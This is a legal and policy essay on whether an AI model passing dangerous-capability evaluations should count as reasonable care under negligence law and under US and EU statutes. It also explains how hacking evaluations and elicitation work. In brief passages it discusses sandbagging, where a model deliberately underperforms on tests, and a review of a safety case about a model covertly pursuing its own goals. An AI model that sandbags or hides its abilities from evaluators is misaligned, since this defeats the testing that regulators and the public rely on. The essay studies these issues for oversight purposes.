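# Can dangerous-capability evaluations support a legal standard of care for AI developers?

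## What the tests are, and what the law means by adequate care

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as break into computer networks on its own or guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It does not test whether the model tends to do so. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before a release to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member has published a framework that names advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. The Forum concedes that setting danger thresholds and judging models against them can be hard.

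A model passes when its result falls below the threshold that the developer or the law has set, which means the testers did not find the dangerous ability. Legislators have begun to write such tests into statutes and bills. A court may therefore have to decide whether a developer took adequate care when its model passed and then contributed to serious harm.

### One evaluation, from threat to release

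Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of hacking ability in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

Testers must first choose a fairly specific threat. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines one by its attacker, method and target. Its example is a technical non-expert who, with the model's help, can match an apprentice security worker at finding and exploiting software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The improvement over what the person could do without the model is called uplift. The paper recommends testing the easiest such scenarios, since a model that cannot enable simple attacks is unlikely to enable sophisticated ones. Google DeepMind's team, worried that a model could make major cyberattacks much cheaper, studied more than ten of the most damaging ones from the previous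 fifteen years, split each into seven phases, and asked specialists to estimate what each phase had cost the attacker.

Testers build tasks that stand in for the threat, because they can't let a model attack a real power grid. For hacking, these are usually "capture the flag" challenges, where the model must get into a target system and find a hidden string of characters. The string makes scoring easy. Google DeepMind and an outside partner wrote 50 of these challenges, 12 of them hard, each testing a single skill such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. They expected that set to become too easy for models, so they then wrote harder challenges that chain several stages into a full attack.

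Next, testers run the model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Google DeepMind's scaffold prompted the model to make and revise plans, and let it run commands, write scripts and search the web. The model had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough. Testers also limit the computing used on each attempt, often with a token budget, which is a limit on how much text the model may read and write. Sometimes they limit time instead. In its tests of AI research ability, Google DeepMind allowed 16 attempts of two hours each. This work of getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation. It matters because a model that fails in ten attempts may succeed in two hundred.

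Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. On two of the 11, it found an unintended shortcut, but specialists who read the transcripts counted them because they concluded that it could probably have solved both properly. The model solved none of the 13 full-attack challenges.

Google DeepMind then compared these scores with two thresholds. The score of 11 out of 12 reached the lower one, which serves as a warning. The higher one, the "critical capability level", marks the point at which the model could add to expected harm on a severe scale. The company concluded from the preliminary score of zero out of 13 that the model was still below this level. It also found that the model had not reached a critical level in any other area, and deemed it acceptable for deployment, keeping the safeguards against cyber misuse in place as a precaution.

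So the pass depended on the second set of tasks, which the developer had commissioned because the first was about to become too easy, and on how specialists interpreted the results. That isn't improper, and the newer tasks do look more like real attacks. Still, a pass is a judgment rather than a direct measurement. Claude Mythos 5 also passed in June 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, judged that it fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

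The procedure has kept the same basic structure since Gemini 3 Pro, which is now a year old. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again runs from threat modelling to an assessment against capability levels, with separate headings for elicitation and for deliberate underperformance by the model.

### The inference behind a pass

A developer that relies on a test score to release a model is arguing that the testers did not find a dangerous ability, so the model does not have it and is safe enough to release. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, and *Safety Cases* (2024) lists its premises. A model that fails the stand-in tasks must also be unable to do the dangerous tasks they represent. Extra training on the stand-in tasks must reliably bring out whatever ability the model has. The model must not gain the ability as it learns or as people modify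 it after release. And the people who imagined the threats must be about as inventive as the people who will later try to misuse the model.

Failing to find a dangerous capability doesn't show that the model lacks it if the testers gave the model too few tools or attempts, if the tasks were poor stand-ins for the capability, or if the model was sandbagging (performing below its real ability). Goemans and colleagues also worry that evaluators under commercial pressure have a reason to pick tasks that the model does badly on.

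*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives one estimate of how much is lost at this step. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. For each body of test results, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly at the kind of task in the tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the ability in actual use. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had relied on the argument for any release, so their findings are not a judgment of a release decision. They considered the argument unusually explicit for the field, and vaguer arguments would probably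 not do better.

Even if a model cannot do what the testers tested, it may not be safe enough to release, because somebody may cause harm by a route that nobody tested. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evaluators generally assess one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several, and that it is unclear whether the results overstate or understate the risk. The released model may also differ from the tested one. For example, outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro worked on an earlier version, which Google DeepMind judged to be materially the same.

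Inability arguments also work only until models gain the dangerous ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that models would eventually cross the thresholds, and that developers would then have to argue that the ability will not lead to unacceptable harm. This has partly happened. In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, though not novel ones. For the known weapons, it relied on a corresponding set of protections instead of a passed test.

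### Negligence

Under negligence law, someone who carelessly injures another person must pay for the damage. American judges have made most of this law, state by state. As Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the injured party must prove duty, breach, causation and injury, each as more likely than not.

If an attacker uses a released model to write a computer worm that wrecks a hospital's equipment, the hospital must prove duty, breach, causation and injury to win a negligence claim against the developer. Duty means that the developer owed the hospital care. It usually did, because courts recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others, although some courts are reluctant to extend it to harm done by third parties. Breach means that the developer fell short of reasonable care, the conduct expected of a sensible firm in the same position.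 Causation means that the damage would not have happened without the breach and was foreseeable. Injury means physical harm or property damage; lost profits alone usually do not qualify.

Passing an evaluation bears mainly on breach. It may hurt the developer on causation, since a firm that tested its model for hacking ability will struggle to argue that it could not foresee hacking. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) similarly argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that AI companies help to show that misuse is foreseeable when they openly acknowledge that it is possible.

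Breach depends on how a developer behaved, which a test result alone doesn't show. A developer may test sloppily and happen to have a harmless model, while another may test thoroughly and miss a danger that nobody could have found. Only the first was careless, whatever the scores were. So a court will want to know how a developer tested its model, not just that the model passed.

The best-known account of how much care is enough comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed her. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before. Had he been aboard he would have found the leak, and the tugs nearby could have pumped her out; instead she sank with her cargo of flour. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) Judge Learned Hand, of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, reasoned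 that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of taking precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable when

B < P × L

To use invented figures, suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $2 million and remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 billion loss. P × L is then $5 million, which is more than the testing would cost, so the developer has a duty to do the extra testing. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, P × L would be $500,000, and the developer would have no such duty.

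Testing enters this formula twice, as a precaution with its own cost and as evidence about P, which determines what other precautions the developer owes. A false pass makes P look smaller than it is, so the developer skips safeguards that the true figure would have required. No one has a reliable figure for P. Goemans and colleagues chose a verbal risk threshold over a numerical one because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. Hand didn't use figures either. He considered the short January days and the crowded wartime harbour, and held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. He also held that tying a barge up properly does not always excuse leaving it unattended. By analogy, a good test would not always excuse a missing safeguard.

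A developer might answer that its testing matched industry practice. Hand had already rejected that defence in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York met a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so both missed a forecast that should have sent them into shelter. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios as a matter of course, but the Second Circuit still held the tugs liable. Receivers were cheap and reasonably reliable, and Hand concluded that the few who had thought them necessary were right and the rest "too slack". Common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", and courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

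One laboratory's more thorough testing could therefore become the standard for its rivals. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force because American courts ask what is reasonable, not merely what is common. But Choi thinks that a reasonable developer need not adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. He also suggests that AI might be better served by the standard for doctors, who meet their duty by following any recognised school of practice. If courts took that view, *The T. J. Hooper* would matter much less and an industry-standard test would count for considerably more. By contrast, *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, for the rule that people with superior skill or knowledge must take care that matches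 it. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on general-purpose AI developers in 2024, so all these arguments rest on analogy.

Under strict liability, by contrast, a firm must pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably join the list, though judges are hesitant to lengthen it. Where strict liability applies, passing an evaluation is no defence, because the court does not consider how careful the firm was.

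### Four weights a pass could carry

Within negligence, asking whether a pass "counts" as care is too coarse. A court or legislature could treat it as any of the following:

1. A minimum whose absence shows fault. A developer that skipped the test was careless; one that ran it and passed has only avoided that charge.
2. Evidence of care, which the judge or jury weighs along with everything else.
3. A rebuttable presumption of care. The court assumes that the developer took care unless the injured party disproves it.
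4. A complete shield. The developer is not liable, even if the injured party could prove carelessness.

If the law treats a test as a minimum requirement, the test only has to be worth its cost. A test that catches half of all dangerous models is well worth running, and its false passes matter little in court because passing gives the developer no legal protection.

Passing a test is evidence that a model is harmless only if harmless models are more likely to pass than dangerous ones, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have the dangerous ability, and a test that never fails a harmless model. If the test catches half of the dangerous models, 950 models pass and 50 of those, about 5%, are dangerous. If it catches 95 of the 100, 905 pass and 5 of those, about 0.6%, are dangerous. In both cases, the developers can truthfully say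 that their models passed. A judge who only has to weigh evidence can account for this difference by hearing experts on how good the test was and discounting the pass accordingly.

A presumption removes some of that discounting. The injured party must prove breach anyway, so a presumption matters only because it requires her to bring evidence against this particular pass. For that she needs the prompts, the number of attempts and the transcripts, all of which the developer holds. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers document their elicitation and submit the report and transcripts to independent review. Without a measure like this, the presumption would be rebuttable in theory but not in practice. The test must also be right often enough, when run by enough different evaluators, for a court to presume that it was right this time.

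With a shield, nobody can correct a mistaken pass after the harm, so the legislature has to decide beforehand that the test is good enough for every model it covers, even for models and methods of attack that do not exist yet. A shield would also displace the rule in *The T. J. Hooper*, leaving developers with no reason in negligence law to improve on the prescribed test once it became outdated. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may make regulatory compliance a full defence, but urge them to do so cautiously. A shield would also have to be limited to the kind of harm the test measures, because a model that solves none of 13 hacking challenges may still be able to help someone make a biological virus.

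## Establish what weight the law would put on the tests

American states and the European Union have enacted several laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, but none gives a developer a defence to a damages claim because its model passed a dangerous-capability evaluation. The laws make developers test and disclose, and leave courts to decide how much weight to give the results. Two state bills would have gone much further. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have shielded developers from liability for many catastrophes. California's SB 813 would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken care. The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would add licensed outside verifiers and leave negligence law in place.

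| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | How good must the testing be? | What a pass does in a damages claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer decides and publishes | Evidence of care |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 2027 | Developer decides and publishes | Evidence of care |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Modelled on SB 53 | Evidence of care |
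| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | "State of the art" | Evidence of care |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | No testing rule | Helps only if nobody could have found the defect |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees; revision announced | Regulator and licensed verifiers decide | Evidence of care |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Under negotiation when reported in September | "Reasonable", undefined | Probably evidence of care |
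| SB 3444 | Not enacted | Developer decides and summarises | Shield, unless the developer was reckless or acted on purpose |
| California SB 813 | Not enacted | Private certifier decides | Rebuttable presumption of care |

### What a court does when the statute is silent

"Evidence of care" appears so often in the table because most of these laws don't mention damages claims. That leaves the ordinary American rule, under which a firm can offer its compliance with a safety statute as evidence of care, but the jury may still find that a reasonable firm would have done more. Breaking the statute has a stronger effect if the legislature meant to prevent that kind of accident and to protect people like the victim. New York courts generally treat breach of a state statute as negligence in itself, California courts presume negligence but let the firm rebut it, and Illinois courts let the jury consider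 the breach as evidence of negligence.

Skipping a compulsory evaluation therefore hurts a developer's legal position more than running it helps, though even the harm from skipping it is uncertain. In the earlier example, where a computer worm wrecked a hospital's equipment, the developer would reply that the state laws are about disclosure, and that a legislature that wanted companies to publish their methods did not necessarily mean to set a standard for preventing worms.

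### Three state laws that leave the test to the developer

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. When the developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outsiders' involvement. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

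Those duties don't specify how many attempts a model should get at each task, what tools it should have, or who should check the score. One developer could allow ten attempts and another two hundred, and both could comply.

California left this open deliberately. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a law that lets companies design their own risk practices, since they hold much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence so that government can check it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This argument has some merit, since a statute that had named Google DeepMind's first set of hacking challenges would now require a test too easy to be very informative.

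In a later court case, proof that a developer complied with SB 53 shows that it followed its published framework, which may not have been enough. The law also gives developers a reason to be vague. A developer that promises two hundred attempts and runs one hundred has broken its own framework, and therefore the statute. A violation is much harder to prove if the developer promised only "appropriate" testing and ran ten attempts, even though that test was worse.

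New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to keep testing records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The ban would have written something close to the negligence standard into the statute, and the records would have given an injured party evidence to dispute a passing test result. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced most of these provisions with duties like California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

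Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups the Illinois law with the other two as closely related frontier-safety statutes, and AEI describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three statutes, then, gives a judge a measure of how thorough an evaluation should have been.

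### European law: better tests, and liability without fault

The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a standard for the test itself. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. Providers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since August 2026.

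"State of the art" is a moving target, which is useful. A developer can't satisfy it for ever with a test that was good in 2025. But the phrase needs content, and under Article 56 that comes from a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it; Meta refused. The code's Safety and Security chapter asks far more of evaluations than any American statute does:

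- The evaluations must be scientifically rigorous. Their results must hold up within the test and outside it, and other people must be able to reproduce them.
- Elicitation must be at least state of the art. Evaluators must guard against sandbagging and match the effort that realistic misusers could make, by adjusting tools, prompts, computing budgets and further training.
- Evaluators need suitable qualifications, and enough time, computing power and access to the model.
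- Qualified independent evaluators must test the model as well, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find suitable evaluators.

None of this comes with numbers, so a developer and a regulator could still disagree about whether two hundred attempts were enough, but that would be the right question to argue about.

Following the code has a modest legal effect. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the Act until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Following such a standard would bring a presumption of conformity, so regulators would assume the provider complied with the Act as far as the standard covered it. The code carries no such presumption, and its drafters noted that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Compliance with the Act is also a matter between the provider and the regulator,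 and doesn't settle whether the provider owes compensation to someone harmed by its model. An American claimant might benefit more from the code than a European developer does, by using it to show a jury what leading developers have agreed is feasible.

Compensation in Europe depends largely on the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so models released before then stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive expressly treats software as a product. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The courts have yet to decide whether a model is defective because a criminal managed to misuse it.

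The directive would not help the hospital. Only natural persons can claim, and damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes doesn't count. A patient injured when the equipment failed could claim, and would have some unusual help with the evidence. Once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its prompts and transcripts. The court must then presume that the model was defective in any of these situations:

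1. The developer fails to disclose what the court ordered.
2. The patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
3. The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.
4. Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

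The developer can rebut each of these presumptions. A breach of Article 55 might trigger the second presumption if courts accept that a duty to evaluate a model is a product safety requirement.

A developer could cite a passed evaluation in its defence, because a manufacturer escapes liability if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". Under the recitals, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the particular manufacturer knew. So a developer must show more than that it looked and found nothing. If a rival laboratory had already published an elicitation method that would have exposed the dangerous capability, the defence fails, even if most of the industry had never used the method. That is stricter than *The T. J. Hooper*, where the court asked whether a prudent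 tug owner would have taken the missing precaution. Member states may also remove this defence for particular kinds of product, within limits.

Claims based on fault remain a matter for each country's own law, because the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a discussion draft titled *The Great American AI Act*. It would have stopped states from regulating frontier developers for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Some of the opposition came from Obernolte's own party. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted Representative Chip Roy of Texas calling federal preemption a "non-starter".

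The sponsors narrowed that clause and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to the Energy and Commerce and the Science committees on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan reported that the change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the co-sponsors wanted to add rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of 19 November that she had released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text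 to follow, so the July wording may change.

Like SB 53, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to publish a framework that covers the risk thresholds "utilized by such developer" and how it assesses models against them. The Act goes further than SB 53 in two ways. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which could include requirements for the tests. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over the previous three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a licensed outside body that assesses a developer's safety measures.

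To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods and how it will keep them up to date. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for not fixing a single testing method in statute. Whether anyone can yet do the verifiers' job depends largely on whether two verifiers would reach the same answer about the same model.

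The verifier judges whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of the model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of each. This test is odd to a negligence lawyer because it compares the benefits of the whole model with all its remaining catastrophic risk, whereas the Hand formula compares the burden of one more precaution with the harm it would prevent.

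The Hand formula and the bill's definition can give opposite answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would bring $20 billion of benefits and $5 billion of expected catastrophic loss. Another $10 million of testing would lead to safeguards that add little to that cost and reduce the expected loss to $4 billion. Under the Hand formula, the developer should do the testing, because it would prevent $1 billion of expected loss for little more than $10 million. Under the bill, the developer's mitigation is already acceptable, because the benefits exceed the expected loss. The bill's definition also tolerates more danger from a more useful model. That is defensible as a way to decide whether society should have the model at all, but it's a poor test of whether the developer was careful.

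A court should therefore be wary of treating a verifier's approval as a finding of reasonable care. The approval would be decent evidence, since the verifier would have had access to unredacted records and would have no stake in the company. But the hospital's lawyer could accept the approval in full and still argue that a cheap extra test would have found the problem.

The bill supports this reading, because it protects verifiers but gives developers no immunity. Somebody harmed by a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed its statutory obligations and the applicable rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. A verifier that carelessly approved a dangerous model might lose its licence, but it would owe the victims nothing, so they would have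 to seek compensation from the developer.

They could still do so under state law. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's office names the three state statutes as its targets. But it preserves "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, which on an ordinary reading includes negligence. Claimants would also have better records than they do now, because the bill would require developers and verifiers to keep unredacted assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years.

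The bill would fine a very large developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the required reports, but it contains no fine for simply failing to reach the acceptable level. A developer could receive a very poor assessment, describe its planned response in writing, and keep its model on the market unless the Commerce Secretary found an *imminent* catastrophic risk.

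### Other plans in Washington

Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported in September that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill with a legal "duty of care" that would require companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, companies could challenge those decisions in federal court, and states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

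Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, added that under the bill the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable steps and send government auditors to test the products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", which is what a developer that has passed an evaluation most needs to know. If Congress leaves the word undefined, a pass will be one piece of evidence among others. The bill may never become law. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected it to face difficulties, and President Trump suggested in September that the government already had the powers it needed.

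According to Rozen's report, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called for scientists at the national laboratories, rather than developers, to test the most powerful models for their ability to enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help develop biological or nuclear weapons. She published a broader framework for catastrophic risks in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* noted that a House Democrat proposed a draft on the same day to make it easier for injured people to sue developers. A pass from a government laboratory would impress a jury more than a pass from the defendant, because the laboratory doesn't profit from the release.

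Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, takes the opposite approach. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Without licensing, judges would have to assess evaluators' competence themselves.

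All these plans assume that adequate tests exist or soon will. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the most important requirements in a blueprint for a federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, relied on methods that "do not yet exist". The same objection applies to any bill that requires an evaluation but leaves others to define a good one later.

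### The two bills that would have given a pass most weight

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in Illinois in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly if it published a safety and security protocol, followed the protocol before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a model's own criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention.

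Recklessness, roughly, means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer that gave its model too few attempts at a test because nobody on the team had thought hard about it was careless but probably not reckless. SB 3444 would have shielded that developer completely.

The bill protects a developer that has a testing procedure and follows it, however weak the procedure is. The protocol only has to contain a "high-level summary" of the developer's testing procedures, thresholds and safeguards. The developer chooses the tests and the thresholds, and no provision requires the model to pass. The summary of what the developer might do if a model crossed a threshold only has to be "illustrative".

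A developer could also qualify with less. It could skip the protocol and the report if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. Developers would be most tempted to use this exemption for frequent small upgrades, in which a new ability can go unnoticed. A developer with a similar protocol would also count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, or if it signed an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The agency would not have to approve the model, or even finish testing it. Illinois would also have granted immunity from negligence claims for a promise to follow the European code, although the code's drafters would not treat even following it as conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act.

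The size threshold produces another strange result. Because the shield covers only critical harms, a developer would face ordinary negligence claims if its model helped injure 99 people but not if it helped injure 100. The shield also doesn't match what developers test for. The bill would not protect a developer if someone used its model to write a worm that did $2 billion of damage, because a computer worm isn't on the list of weapons and a human directed the attack.

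OpenAI initially supported SB 3444 but later reversed its position. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes the company's original argument that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, arguing that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required published safety and child-protection plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, who also teaches law, pointed out that liability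 for highly dangerous corporate activities does not commonly require intent or recklessness, and that fault typically doesn't matter in such cases.

The best argument for a liability shield is that no insurer or company can absorb a loss of many billions of dollars, and that fear of such a loss might keep useful models off the market. Even if that is right, it supports a cap on damages or a public compensation fund at least as well as immunity in return for a summary. SB 3444 would have lapsed anyway once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, such as those the FRONTIER Act would impose.

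California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was a more careful proposal. It would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model then caused personal injury or property damage, the court would have applied a rebuttable presumption that its developer had exercised reasonable care. The presumption would have rested on an outside body's judgment instead of the developer's own score, and injured people could still have sued and tried to rebut it. The reliability of a certificate would still have depended on the tests behind it, which the bill left to the certifiers.

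Its effect would have depended on whether the injured party could obtain the developer's test records. The European directive addresses this problem by presuming that a model was defective if its developer defies an order to hand over the records.

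## Check whether the testers drew out the model's full ability

A court reviewing a developer's test records should first look at how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's full ability. A model's score depends on the tools, time and instructions the testers gave it, and a later user may provide more time or better tools and instructions. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the model can do with better elicitation.

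The gap between a model's measured ability and its full ability can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which better elicitation improved a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Nobody can measure the gap exactly, because that would require knowing the model's true limit. But the test records can show whether the testers failed to try obvious methods. If they did, the developer's claim to have taken reasonable care is weak, whatever the model scored.

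### Tokens, attempts and feedback

An attempt ends when the model runs out of tokens, even if it was close to succeeding. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), an AISI team measured how much this matters. The team tested up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Each model made five separate attempts at each task, with token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual defaults. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to hold, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could continue.

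The results for the five benchmarks outside hacking, averaged across six models, were uneven:

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
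| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

A small token budget doesn't always make a test weak. On HealthBench, 600 times more tokens made almost no difference. The software gains in the table look small partly because they are measured from the most generous published limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

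Low token budgets are especially misleading in tests of hacking ability. All ten models that AISI tried on its 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million or more. AISI found that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A low budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including serious attacks.

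Fixed token budgets also understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. AISI measures ability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the strongest models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less by using fewer tokens. So a developer that keeps the same budget for each release may miss more of the model's ability each time, even though its records show a consistent procedure.

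The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds at a task 26% of the time will still fail ten independent attempts in a row about one time in twenty. Ten failures therefore can't rule out a model that succeeds a quarter of the time, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. A model that succeeds about 1.5% of the time has the same chance of failing 200 attempts in a row. Tests within Google DeepMind's range of 10 to 200 attempts per challenge therefore differ greatly in how low a success rate they can rule out.

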